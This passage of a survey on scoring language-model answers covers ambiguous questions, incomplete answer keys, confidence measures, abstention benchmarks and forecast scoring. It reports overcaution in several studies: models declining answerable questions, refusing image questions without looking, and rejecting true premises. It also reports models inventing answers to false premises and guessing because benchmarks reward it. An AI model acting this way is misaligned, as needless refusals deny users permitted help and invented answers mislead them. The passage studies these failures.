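The test has borderline cases. "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two answers because a revolution replaced Charles X with Louis-Philippe that summer. The answers are compatible if "in 1830" means "at some point in 1830", but not if the questioner assumes that one person ruled all year.

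### AmbigQA, ASQA and MAQA

Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, made the first large collection of such questions from 14,042 real Google queries. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer and rewrote the question to fit each one. A question about when the first Harry Potter film came out, for example, could refer to its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its general release on 16 November. More than half of the development and test questions had several answers. Some of these questions would count as unambiguous under Lee and colleagues' test, such as one about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, where the answers are a peak, a state and a country that all contain the tree.

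In *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) asked for a paragraph that gives all the answers and explains how they relate, as the French question requires. One of their scores is the share of listed answers that appear in the text. It measures only recall, so it favours long responses. A system that returned a whole Wikipedia passage, 197 words on average, included 45% of the listed answers. Another system summarised the same passage in 63 words and included 34%, but human judges rated its responses slightly higher overall. To discourage padding, Stelmakh and colleagues combined a related score and a measure of overlap with human-written answers.

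Yang and colleagues removed ambiguity by using 2,042 questions that clearly ask for several answers, such as the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. Entropy and agreement among samples still helped to predict errors on these questions, whereas semantic entropy was close to guessing on MAQA\*, the later version that asks for only one answer. The wording may explain part of the difference. When a question asks for the complete list, a model that has learned it can repeat it every time, so variation again suggests that the model lacks the answer. Prediction was still weaker than on single-answer questions. For one small model, Qwen1.5 7B, the AUROC of entropy was 0.69 on those and 0.61 on the questions with several answers.

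### One question under four scoring rules

"Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" is an example from Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?* The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Consider two responses:

- Response A: "Scarlett Johansson."
- Response B: "Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Bill Murray in the 2016 film. Which one do you mean?"

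Murray voiced the bear in 2016, so response B contains one correct answer and one false one.

| Scoring rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any listed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Require the full list (F1) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Require each answer with its reading (F1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reward a clarifying question | 0 | 1 |

Accepting any listed answer suits a user who needs only one. Response B fails if the grader, like SimpleQA's, rejects a response that includes a false answer. Accepting any listed answer becomes useless when the list covers every possible response. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested five models on yes-or-no questions such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" Every model scored 100% when the answer key accepted both "yes" and "no".

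Under the full-list rule, *precision* is the share of the response's answers that are on the list, and *recall* is the share of the list that the response covers. F1 is their harmonic mean. Response A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. Response B has a precision and recall of 0.5, so its F1 is also 0.5.

To score answers with their readings, Min and colleagues give each answer a credit $c_i$ between 0 and 1. It is zero if the answer is not on the list. Otherwise it measures how closely the model's rewritten question matches the reference rewrite for that answer. With $m$ answers in the response and $n$ on the list,

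$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{m}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{n}$$

Response A doesn't say which film it means, but a comparison of whole sentences would still give it partial credit because the original question already resembles "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film *The Jungle Book*?" Min and colleagues therefore also use a measure that compares only the words added to or removed from the original question. Under that measure, response A gets no credit.

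The last row of the table follows the grading instructions in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which give credit for any clarifying question, even if the response also includes an answer. So Response B gets full marks despite its false statement.

Response A ranks first under two rules and second under the other two. It misleads a user asking about the 1967 film, and response B misleads a user asking about the 2016 film. Both F1 rules credit response B for its correct half and penalise it for its false half. Only the F1 rule that requires readings also penalises response A for not specifying the film, so that rule is the best of the four for ambiguous wording. The renewable energy question has no separate readings to state, so the full-list rule is enough.

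### Scoring clarifying questions

*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) divides the task into three steps: detecting the ambiguity, asking about it, and answering after the user replies. *Knowing but Not Showing* found that models often detect ambiguity but rarely ask about it. Its test includes 575 ambiguous questions and 425 unambiguous ones. Without the unambiguous questions, a model that always asked for clarification would get full marks, even if it needlessly asked whether a user looking for the Colosseum meant the city or the country.

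Counting clarifying questions also doesn't show whether they were useful. AskBench, the benchmark in *When and What to Ask* (2026), simulates the whole conversation. A second model acts as the user, reveals only what the tested model asks for, and grades the final answer. If the simulated user replied "the 2016 film", response B would fail unless the model corrected its mistake about Murray.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) grades an answer from 0 to 10 against one intended reading. The grading instructions penalise missing information and call for an answer with nothing irrelevant, so a response that covered both films could lose marks for including the one the user didn't mean.

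Whether to ask depends on how much the extra exchange inconveniences the user. Suppose 70% of users mean the 2016 film and a correct answer is worth 1. Naming Johansson is worth 0.7 on average. Asking first and then answering correctly is worth 1 minus a penalty for the extra exchange, so it is better if that penalty is below 0.3. Naming both actors with their films also gives every user the right answer, with a few extra words. Asking makes more sense when there are many readings or each needs a long answer.

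### Incomplete answer lists

A list of correct answers is hard to complete. Min and colleagues compared the answers of two annotators who had worked separately and found an F1 of only 0.61 between them. In a study by Stelmakh and colleagues, paragraphs contained 52% of the listed answers when the writers couldn't see the list and 98% when they could.

An incomplete answer key can give a more knowledgeable model a lower score. Suppose a question has ten correct answers and the key lists six. A model that names all ten has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75, while a model that names only the six listed answers gets a perfect score. If the benchmark instead asks for one answer, a model that picks evenly among the ten will be marked wrong 40% of the time, although every answer it gives is correct. The model will then look overconfident even if its confidence was justified.

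Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, found problems in the answer key of a benchmark whose questions ask for sets of films, species or other things with Wikipedia pages. Some answers that had counted as errors were correct but missing from the key, and some answers in the key lacked support in the source documents. Scales and colleagues rechecked the answers to all 100 test questions by hand.

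*A$^2$Search* (2025) automates part of this work by sampling alternative answers from a model and checking them against evidence, but it still misses any answer the model never proposes. *CulturalCrosswords* (2026) credits listed alternatives but acknowledges that unlisted ones may also be correct.

A grader can also judge whether an answer is correct when the answer key omits it. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) has separate categories for valid answers that are missing from the key and for answers that add correct information to the one in the key. But CAP, an automatic score that the paper examines, rated answers with correct additions too low and partial answers too high.

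A list of correct answers can also be too long. For "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", AmbigQA gives versions for different years, although "latest" allows only one. Tang and colleagues corrected such errors when they built AmbigQA-HQ, a set of 100 ambiguous questions drawn mostly from AmbigQA. Even after careful checking, annotators could reasonably disagree about whether a list of actors who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* should include Jim Cummings, who voiced it in the 2003 sequel, *The Jungle Book 2*.

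### Why confidence falls when more answers are correct

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these problems in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* by choosing subjects whose answers can be listed in full. Their benchmark, MACE, has 12,000 questions about awards, political offices, regions, numbers, rivers and languages, split equally among questions with one, two, four and six correct answers.

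Each question asks for a single answer, for example "Name one person who received this award between these years." Widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the rest of the question. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of having more correct answers than in AmbigQA, where ambiguous questions may also be about harder subjects.

Wang and colleagues tested 15 ways of measuring confidence. The table shows accuracy and four of these measures for Llama 3.1 70B.

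| Correct answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8% | 57.9% | 49.7% | 45.2% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Probability of "True" when shown candidate answers | 88.1% | 87.8% | 87.1% | 87.8% |

Agreement among sampled answers was close to accuracy on questions with one correct answer but 26 percentage points below it on questions with six. Wang and colleagues illustrate the reason with headache drugs. If 18 of 20 samples correctly name acetaminophen as the active ingredient in Tylenol, confidence is 0.9. If the question instead asks for any suitable over-the-counter headache drug, six samples may say acetaminophen and twelve ibuprofen. Eighteen samples are still correct, but confidence in acetaminophen is only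 0.3.

Stated confidence and the probability of "True" hardly changed, because judging one answer doesn't require choosing among several. They were far too high throughout.

Agreement fell by 15.4 points for the 70B model but only 5.6 for the 8B version. Wang and colleagues suggest, much as Tomov and colleagues did for MAQA\*, that larger models have learned more of the correct answers and alternate among them. In the extreme case, a model that has learned only one of six laureates and always names that person has an agreement of 1. A model that has learned all six and names them equally often has an agreement of 1/6, although it is just as accurate.

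The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Wang and colleagues counted the different answers that each model gave substantial probability to, and found that larger models usually had higher counts. For GPT-4o, agreement fell as the count rose, with rank correlations between −0.68 and −0.82. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation was −0.39 on single-answer questions and only −0.06 on questions with six answers. The count also includes wrong answers, so it isn't a pure measure of knowledge.

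### Adding up confidence over several answers

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the sampled responses instead of looking only at the most common answer. In the headache example, the idea is to credit the model for both drugs. If $s_1, \dots, s_{20}$ are the sampled responses and $p(s_i)$ is the probability of each exact wording, the simplest version of the score is

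$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{20} p(s_i)$$

Repeated responses count each time, so the score can exceed 1. A wording with probability $p(s)$ appears in that fraction of samples and adds $p(s)$ whenever it does. The average score is therefore

$$20 \sum_s p(s)^2$$

Suppose one model gives two correct answers a probability of 0.45 each and spreads the remaining 0.10 over ten guesses. Another gives one answer 0.45 and spreads the remaining 0.55 over 55 guesses. Agreement is about 0.45 for both, but the formula gives average sums of 8.1 and 4.2, so the method scores the first model higher for having two strong answers. This only partly solves the problem, because a model that always gave the same wording would score 20.

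Agreement predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.802 on single-answer questions and 0.753 on the full mixture of MACE questions. The sum scored 0.805 and 0.767. Wang and colleagues say that existing methods "collapse" on such mixtures, but agreement lost about 0.05, and the sum still lost about 0.04. For Qwen 2.5 32B, asking the model whether its answer was true worked better than agreement, with an AUROC of 0.770 compared with 0.713.

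The sum can overstate confidence when only one answer is correct. If a model gives Canberra and Sydney a probability of 0.45 each as the capital of Australia, a random response is right only 45% of the time, but the score is still 8.1, as if both cities were correct. On 500 single-answer search questions, the sum did slightly worse than agreement, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.780. The score also can't serve as a probability, and dividing by the total doesn't help, because the shares of all the answers then always add up to 1. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the result was no better than guessing.

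### Using predicted ambiguity

A system could treat varied answers differently if it knew whether the question was ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the probability $a$ that a question has several plausible answers. They also trained two small networks to predict errors from uncertainty measures, one for ambiguous questions and one for unambiguous ones. The combined prediction is

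$$(1-a)\,E_{\text{unambiguous}} + a\,E_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

The score measures how well the system chooses which answers to withhold. A score of 0 is as good as choosing at random, and 1 means withholding all the wrong answers before any correct ones. The table shows results for Qwen3 14B. "True labels" means the system used the dataset's ambiguity labels instead of the classifier's predictions.

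| Dataset and uncertainty measure | No ambiguity signal | Predicted ambiguity | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six measures | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, all six measures | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Predicted ambiguity helped a lot when the system had one uncertainty measure, but little when it had all six. The predictions also often worked better than the true labels, which is suspicious because the classifier's AUROC for ambiguity was only 0.61 to 0.73. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this happened because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the classifier may detect signs of error that have little to do with ambiguity.

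The study's example also supports this. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" could mean all 256 or the 21 before the difficulty levels off, while the number of lines in a sonnet has one correct answer. The classifier gave the two questions similar ambiguity scores, 0.53 and 0.44. Yet a related version of the system lowered the predicted chance of error on the Pac-Man question from 73.8% to 0.0%. The researchers also chose their settings using the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they reported results on, so the gains may be somewhat too high.

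### Ambiguity that depends on the model

Tang and colleagues argue that the right response to an ambiguous question depends on which answers the model can produce. They use *world ambiguity* for the number of correct answers a question has, and *model ambiguity* for the number of those answers the model can give. If a model can answer a question for both *Jungle Book* films, it should ask which one the user means. If it can answer only for the 2016 film, it should give that answer, and if it can answer for neither, it should abstain.

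The CircleClar method estimates which answers a model has learned. The model lists possible answers six times. For each candidate, it writes a clarified question, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?", and answers that question ten times. The candidate stays on the list if at least six of the ten responses match it. A factual error that the model consistently repeats will also pass this check.

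On AmbigQA-HQ, the lists for GPT-5.4-mini had an average F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.59 when the model listed the answers once. For the stronger GPT-5.5, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.69 and 0.68. An adapted version of Hou and colleagues' clarification method did better, at 0.78.

A model can be right to answer, ask for clarification or abstain, but for the wrong reason. For example, it may ask for clarification after finding two false answers. Tang and colleagues therefore use four increasingly strict criteria. The most lenient checks only the type of response. For questions on which the model should ask, the second requires at least two correct answers in the model's estimated list, the third also forbids wrong ones, and the strictest requires every correct answer the model can give.

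Scoring against model ambiguity shows whether a model acts sensibly on what it knows, but it is unsuitable for ranking models by knowledge. A model that knows only the 2016 film gets full marks for "Scarlett Johansson", while one that knows both films loses marks for the same response. A user who meant the 1967 film gets a wrong answer from either model. Tang and colleagues also leave out cases where a model knows of another reading but can't answer it. Such a model could still reply "Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film; I don't know about the 1967 one."

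## How should an ill-posed or unknowable question be scored?

How much the reply "I don't know" helps the user depends on what is wrong with the question. Many benchmarks still accept it for any question without an answer, because a model that gives this reply at least invents nothing.

| Problem | Example | What "I don't know" leaves out | Response that deserves full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | Which is Jamie Feldman's best cookbook? | The cookbooks probably don't exist | "I know of no cookbook by Jamie Feldman." |
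| Missing information | My dog needs 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much should I give her? | The answer depends on her weight | "Multiply her weight in kilograms by 5 mg. What does she weigh?" |
| Nonsense | What is the boiling point of a mortgage? | Mortgages have no boiling point | "The question makes no sense, because a mortgage is not a substance." |
| Lost evidence | What did Aristotle and Alexander discuss at their first private dinner? | Nobody else knows either | "No record survives, so nobody can know." |

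"I don't know" comes closest to full marks when the evidence is lost, because there is little else to say. In the other three cases, it leaves the user with a mistaken belief or without the detail that would make the question answerable.

Even when the evidence for an exact answer is lost, an AI can sometimes estimate a range. Nobody counted the hairs on Julius Caesar's head, but a full head of hair has roughly 100,000, and the Roman biographer Suetonius described Caesar as balding. "Probably well below 100,000" is therefore a better answer than "I don't know". A grader can't compare this range with the true number, but can check whether the evidence supports it and whether it is narrower than a wild guess.

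### The threshold rule

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a benchmark, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a higher expected score if it guesses, because a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none.

They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the prompt and scoring each response as follows:

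$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains} \\ -\dfrac{t}{1-t} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Abstaining always scores zero, so answering is better on average only when the model's confidence $p$ is greater than the threshold $t$.

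For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. Answering then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 at 70%. The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects to 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would have a positive expected score at any confidence above two thirds, so a model with 70% confidence would lower its expected score by obeying the instruction.

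The table gives the expected score from answering. A threshold of zero is ordinary right-or-wrong marking.

| Confidence | $t = 0$ | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Earlier versions of the American SAT already penalized wrong answers. The new part is telling the model what the penalty is and adding it to benchmarks that developers already use. A model that is told the penalty can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does better when it is high and a bold one does better when it is low. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call such tests "open rubric" evaluations in the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes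 hallucinations*.

Models don't necessarily adjust correctly to a stated confidence threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B gave its own confidence too little weight when deciding whether to answer. A rise of one percentage point in its confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold. When no threshold was stated, the model was as likely to answer as to abstain at about 39% confidence. Training might help, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train one model for the full range of thresholds, which failed to produce a consistent strategy.

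The rule also fails when the best answer is a probability. Before a fair coin toss, "heads" and "tails" each have a probability of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.75, either guess has an expected score of −1, so the rule favors abstaining. At a threshold of 0.4, it favors guessing. "Even odds" is the best answer at any threshold, but the rule has no category for it. If the grader counts it as abstention, a model that gives the correct odds scores no better than one with no information about the coin. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. Questions about chance need a score for the stated probability itself.

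The rule can work for ill-posed questions if the answer key includes the appropriate objection. At a threshold of 0.75, inventing a Feldman cookbook would then score −3, saying "I don't know" would score 0, and pointing out the false premise would score 1.

A model given a question that may be ill-posed must judge the question as well as its answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that ordinary confidence measures showed whether an attempted answer was right, but not whether the question was sound. On questions with naturally occurring false premises, classifiers trained on the models' outputs scored 0.50 to 0.54, where 0.50 is chance, although a probe of the models' internal states did much better. A single confidence threshold is therefore unlikely to catch both wrong answers and faulty questions.

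### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

Researchers built the first widely used tests of this kind in 2022 and 2023. SelfAware and Known-Unknown Questions mixed answerable and unanswerable questions and used text similarity to recognise when a model had abstained. CREPE collected questions from a Reddit forum, and about a quarter of the questions had false premises. These tests are now mainly of historical interest, though newer benchmarks reuse some of their questions.

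AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, combines 17 existing datasets, including Known-Unknown Questions, with three new ones made by deleting the background information from mathematics and science questions. It covers false premises, missing context, unclear intentions, subjective questions, unknown answers and answers that may have changed since the model's training. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

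Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Abstention recall was nearly perfect on one set of well-known questions with unknown answers, but close to zero on MediQ, a dataset of medical questions with missing details. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the versions they were trained from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where it made answers more accurate. The models often expressed doubt in their written steps but still gave a definite final answer. Giving them more room to reason raised accuracy but didn't improve abstention, and sometimes made it worse.

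Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the training rewards definite answers too strongly. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) supports this explanation. When a question lacked a necessary premise, reasoning models wrote two to four times as much as usual. They often detected the gap early but kept generating guesses about what the user meant instead of reporting it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests the harm is avoidable, because abstention improved when training also rewarded efficient reasoning.

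The 24% figure comes from two mid-sized open models, so it doesn't show how current frontier models behave. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it was right in 88% of the cases people checked. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces the judge's instructions, which include the label that says whether the model should abstain. The judge needs only the response to decide whether the model did abstain, and seeing the label may bias it towards agreeing with the label. This bias would probably affect both versions of a model, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the individual scores.

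AbstentionBench also scores different kinds of abstention alike, so "I don't know" counts as much as asking for a missing detail such as the dog's weight. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) adds that the benchmark does not distinguish unanswerable questions from those that are too hard for the model. A model that admits it can't solve a very hard mathematics problem gets no credit, because the problem has a known answer.

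### Newer tests of false premises and nonsense

*PhantomBench* (2026) tests false premises using more than 60,000 plausible names and terms for things that don't exist. None of the 23 models tested abstained reliably. They often recognised that something didn't exist when asked directly, but did worse when a question assumed it existed. They would probably handle "Did Jamie Feldman write a cookbook?" better than "Which is Jamie Feldman's best cookbook?" A benchmark that asks only the first kind of question would make models look safer than they are.

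Peter Gostev's BullshitBench has 100 nonsense questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models grade each response as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance of the nonsense. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports clear pushback rates from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91%, GPT-5.4 scored 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%. Extra reasoning did not reliably improve scores, and it lowered them for several model families.

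These results are from early 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones at the top. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, which may have favoured Claude models. The three grades are still more informative than a yes or no. When Gostev added a GPT-5.5 chat model in May, *BullshitBench v2* recorded 34 clear objections, 39 partial ones and 27 acceptances. In the 39 partial objections, the model noticed some problem but still went along with the question.

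BullshitBench has no sensible questions for comparison. A program that replied "This question makes no sense" to everything would score 100%.

### How matched questions expose too much caution

A test of ill-posed questions should also include answerable ones and count needless objections, so that a model can't score well by declining everything. For example, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, but declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. The low rate on answerable questions shows that the model wasn't simply declining everything when it handled the other 30.9% of false premises well.

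Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods for catching false premises usually cause models to reject true ones too. They scored responses to both kinds of question on a five-point scale. If the premise is false, a response gets 5 for clearly identifying and explaining the error and 1 for ignoring or reinforcing it. If the premise is true, a response gets 5 for not objecting and 1 for wrongly "correcting" the user.

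Wang and colleagues also read 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found false premises in about 13%. The sample is small, so the true share could be roughly 8% to 21%, but many benchmarks have a much higher share. When they weighted their results by the 13% figure, the best method was to answer the question without any special check.

Fact-checking was the weak point. On one benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7% of false premises but also 23.7% of true ones. If those rates held for 1,000 ordinary questions, 130 of them with a false premise, the model would correctly object to 122 of those 130 and wrongly object to 206 of the other 870, so most of its objections would be mistaken.

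The strictest comparison uses matched pairs, which differ only in whether an answer is available. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic. Each question appeared once with the right answer among the options and once with that answer replaced by a wrong one. Both versions also included the option "I abstain from answering".

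The table shows five of the eight models tested. Abstention F1 combines two fractions: a model's appropriate abstentions out of all its abstentions, and its appropriate abstentions out of its appropriate abstentions plus all its wrong answers. The first row is a hypothetical program that always abstains.

| Model | Abstains, right answer present | Abstains, right answer removed | Difference (points) | Abstention F1 |
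|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.667 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 | 0.618 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 | 0.465 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 | 0.464 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 | 0.134 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 | 0.029 |

A program that always abstains has a higher F1 than any real model. Comparing abstention rates with and without the right answer identifies such a program, because its rate is the same in both versions. Across all eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the change was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable.

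The scores that Wilcox and colleagues report also imply that, when the correct option was present, Astra was right about 34% of the time and wrong 3%, while Sol was right about 57% and wrong 42%. Sol is more accurate, but the threshold rule with $t = 0.75$ would give it about −0.69 points per question and Astra about 0.25. Neither model was told about such a penalty, so the comparison shows how much the scoring rule affects the results, not how well the models would adjust their answers to it.

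Astra's abstentions were not very selective either. When the right answer was missing from the options, it abstained 11 percentage points more often but chose a wrong option 23 points more often. No Arctic expert checked the questions behind any of these figures, so some answer keys may be wrong.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark about changes visible in satellite images, shows the same excessive caution in a task where models can use tools. Most of the tested models correctly answered "insufficient evidence" in at least 30 of 36 attempts at unanswerable questions. But GPT-6 Astra also gave that answer in 38.8% of attempts at questions that required recognising something in an image, usually without looking at one. It declined 25 of those questions on all three attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time, so there was enough evidence to answer at least those 12.

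Even one example in a prompt can make models too cautious. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) added an example of an unanswerable question to the instructions for 13 models. The models then declined 272 answerable questions that they had previously attempted. In 76% of these cases, the earlier answer had an F1 of at least 0.5 against the reference answer, so most of the answers lost were reasonable.

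Matched questions are useful even if a developer trains a model specifically for the test. The Bias Benchmark for QA asks about people from different social groups, once with too little context to answer and once with enough. A model that always chooses "not enough information" therefore fails the half with enough context. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ* page now lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models, so new pairs need subtler differences.

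### Who decides that a question is unknowable?

A benchmark's makers usually decide which questions are unknowable based on what they could find. In AbstentionBench, "answer unknown" means that a question has no documented, commonly agreed answer. That is easier to check than whether any obtainable evidence could settle the question, but the label also covers problems that somebody may yet solve.

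Specialists may know of evidence that the question's writers missed, and they may disagree about how much the evidence shows. One historian might call the population of an ancient city unknowable, while another estimates a range from the area inside its walls. The second answer deserves credit if the method is sound, even if the question is labeled "unknowable".

Whether a question is unanswerable can depend on the model being tested. Kirichenko and colleagues label certain questions about current events unanswerable if the answer has changed since the latest date covered by the models' training data. That label is wrong for a newer model whose training data includes the new answer, and for an older model that can look it up with web search.

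New methods can also recover evidence that seemed lost. In 2023, researchers used X-ray scans and machine learning to read words inside a scroll that nobody had opened since Vesuvius erupted in AD 79. In 2020, a benchmark's makers could reasonably have labeled the scroll's contents unknowable. Like "unsolved", the label "unknowable" therefore needs a date, and it should come with a list of the evidence the makers considered. If a model answers such a question anyway, a grader should check the evidence it offers before marking the answer wrong.

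## How should predictions of chance events be scored?

If a forecast gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, we will know by tomorrow evening whether it rained, but that one outcome can't show whether the forecast was good. Rain would also be consistent with a forecast of 50% or 95%, and when the true chance is 70%, it stays dry three times in ten.

Many outcomes together are more informative than one. Suppose every event in a series has a true chance of 70%. One forecaster always reports 70% and another always reports 90%. When an event happens, the 90% forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.08 (0.01 compared with 0.09). When it doesn't happen, the 70% forecaster's is better by 0.32 (0.49 compared with 0.81). The 70% forecaster is ahead overall if more than a fifth of the events fail to happen. If the events are independent, the chance that the 70% forecaster is ahead is 30% after one event,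 62% after ten, 92% after 50 and 98% after 100.

Smaller differences in skill take more questions to detect. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an analysis of two forecasters, one perfect and one noisier, whose scores differed by 6.5%. The noisier one would still win a 50-question tournament 24% of the time. Measuring calibration precisely also takes many events. If 100 events each have a 70% chance, usually between 61 and 79 of them will happen. Narrowing that range to between 67% and 73% takes about 900 events.

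### The Murphy decomposition

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three parts. Sort $N$ forecasts into groups, so that all $n_k$ forecasts in group $k$ state the same probability $p_k$. Let $\bar o_k$ be the share of events in that group that happened, and $\bar o$ the share that happened overall. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar o_k - \bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

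Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is high when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. (Forecasters also say that a question "resolves" when its outcome becomes known, which is unrelated.) Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened, so the forecaster can't change it.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why calibration alone is not enough. A conclave of 100 cardinals will elect one of them pope, and two forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance. The first gives every cardinal 1%. The second gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95.

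| | 1% for everyone | 10% for front-runners, 0.5% for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.0098 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The first forecaster has perfect calibration without knowing anything about the candidates. The second has a better Brier score because the gain in resolution is larger than the loss in reliability. That loss is poor evidence against the second forecaster, because there was only one election. One of the five front-runners became pope, so the observed rate was 20% when the forecast was 10%. If none of them had won, the rate would have been 0%, which is just as far from the forecast.

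The three parts are hardest to interpret when the questions cover different subjects. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the decomposition suits repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. Suppose half the questions are about fair coins and half about events with a 1% chance. A forecaster who knows only these two rates gets a resolution of 0.060, even though they can't tell which coins will land heads.

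Averaging over topics can also hide errors. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some very important areas.

### Correcting for difficult questions

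A forecaster who gives fair coins a 50% chance of heads can't do any better, but their Brier score is 0.25. Another forecaster says 85% for events with a true chance of 95%. Their expected score is

$$0.95 \times 0.15^2 + 0.05 \times 0.85^2 = 0.0575$$

This score looks far better, but only the second forecaster made a mistake. Knowing the true chance would have lowered their score to 0.0475.

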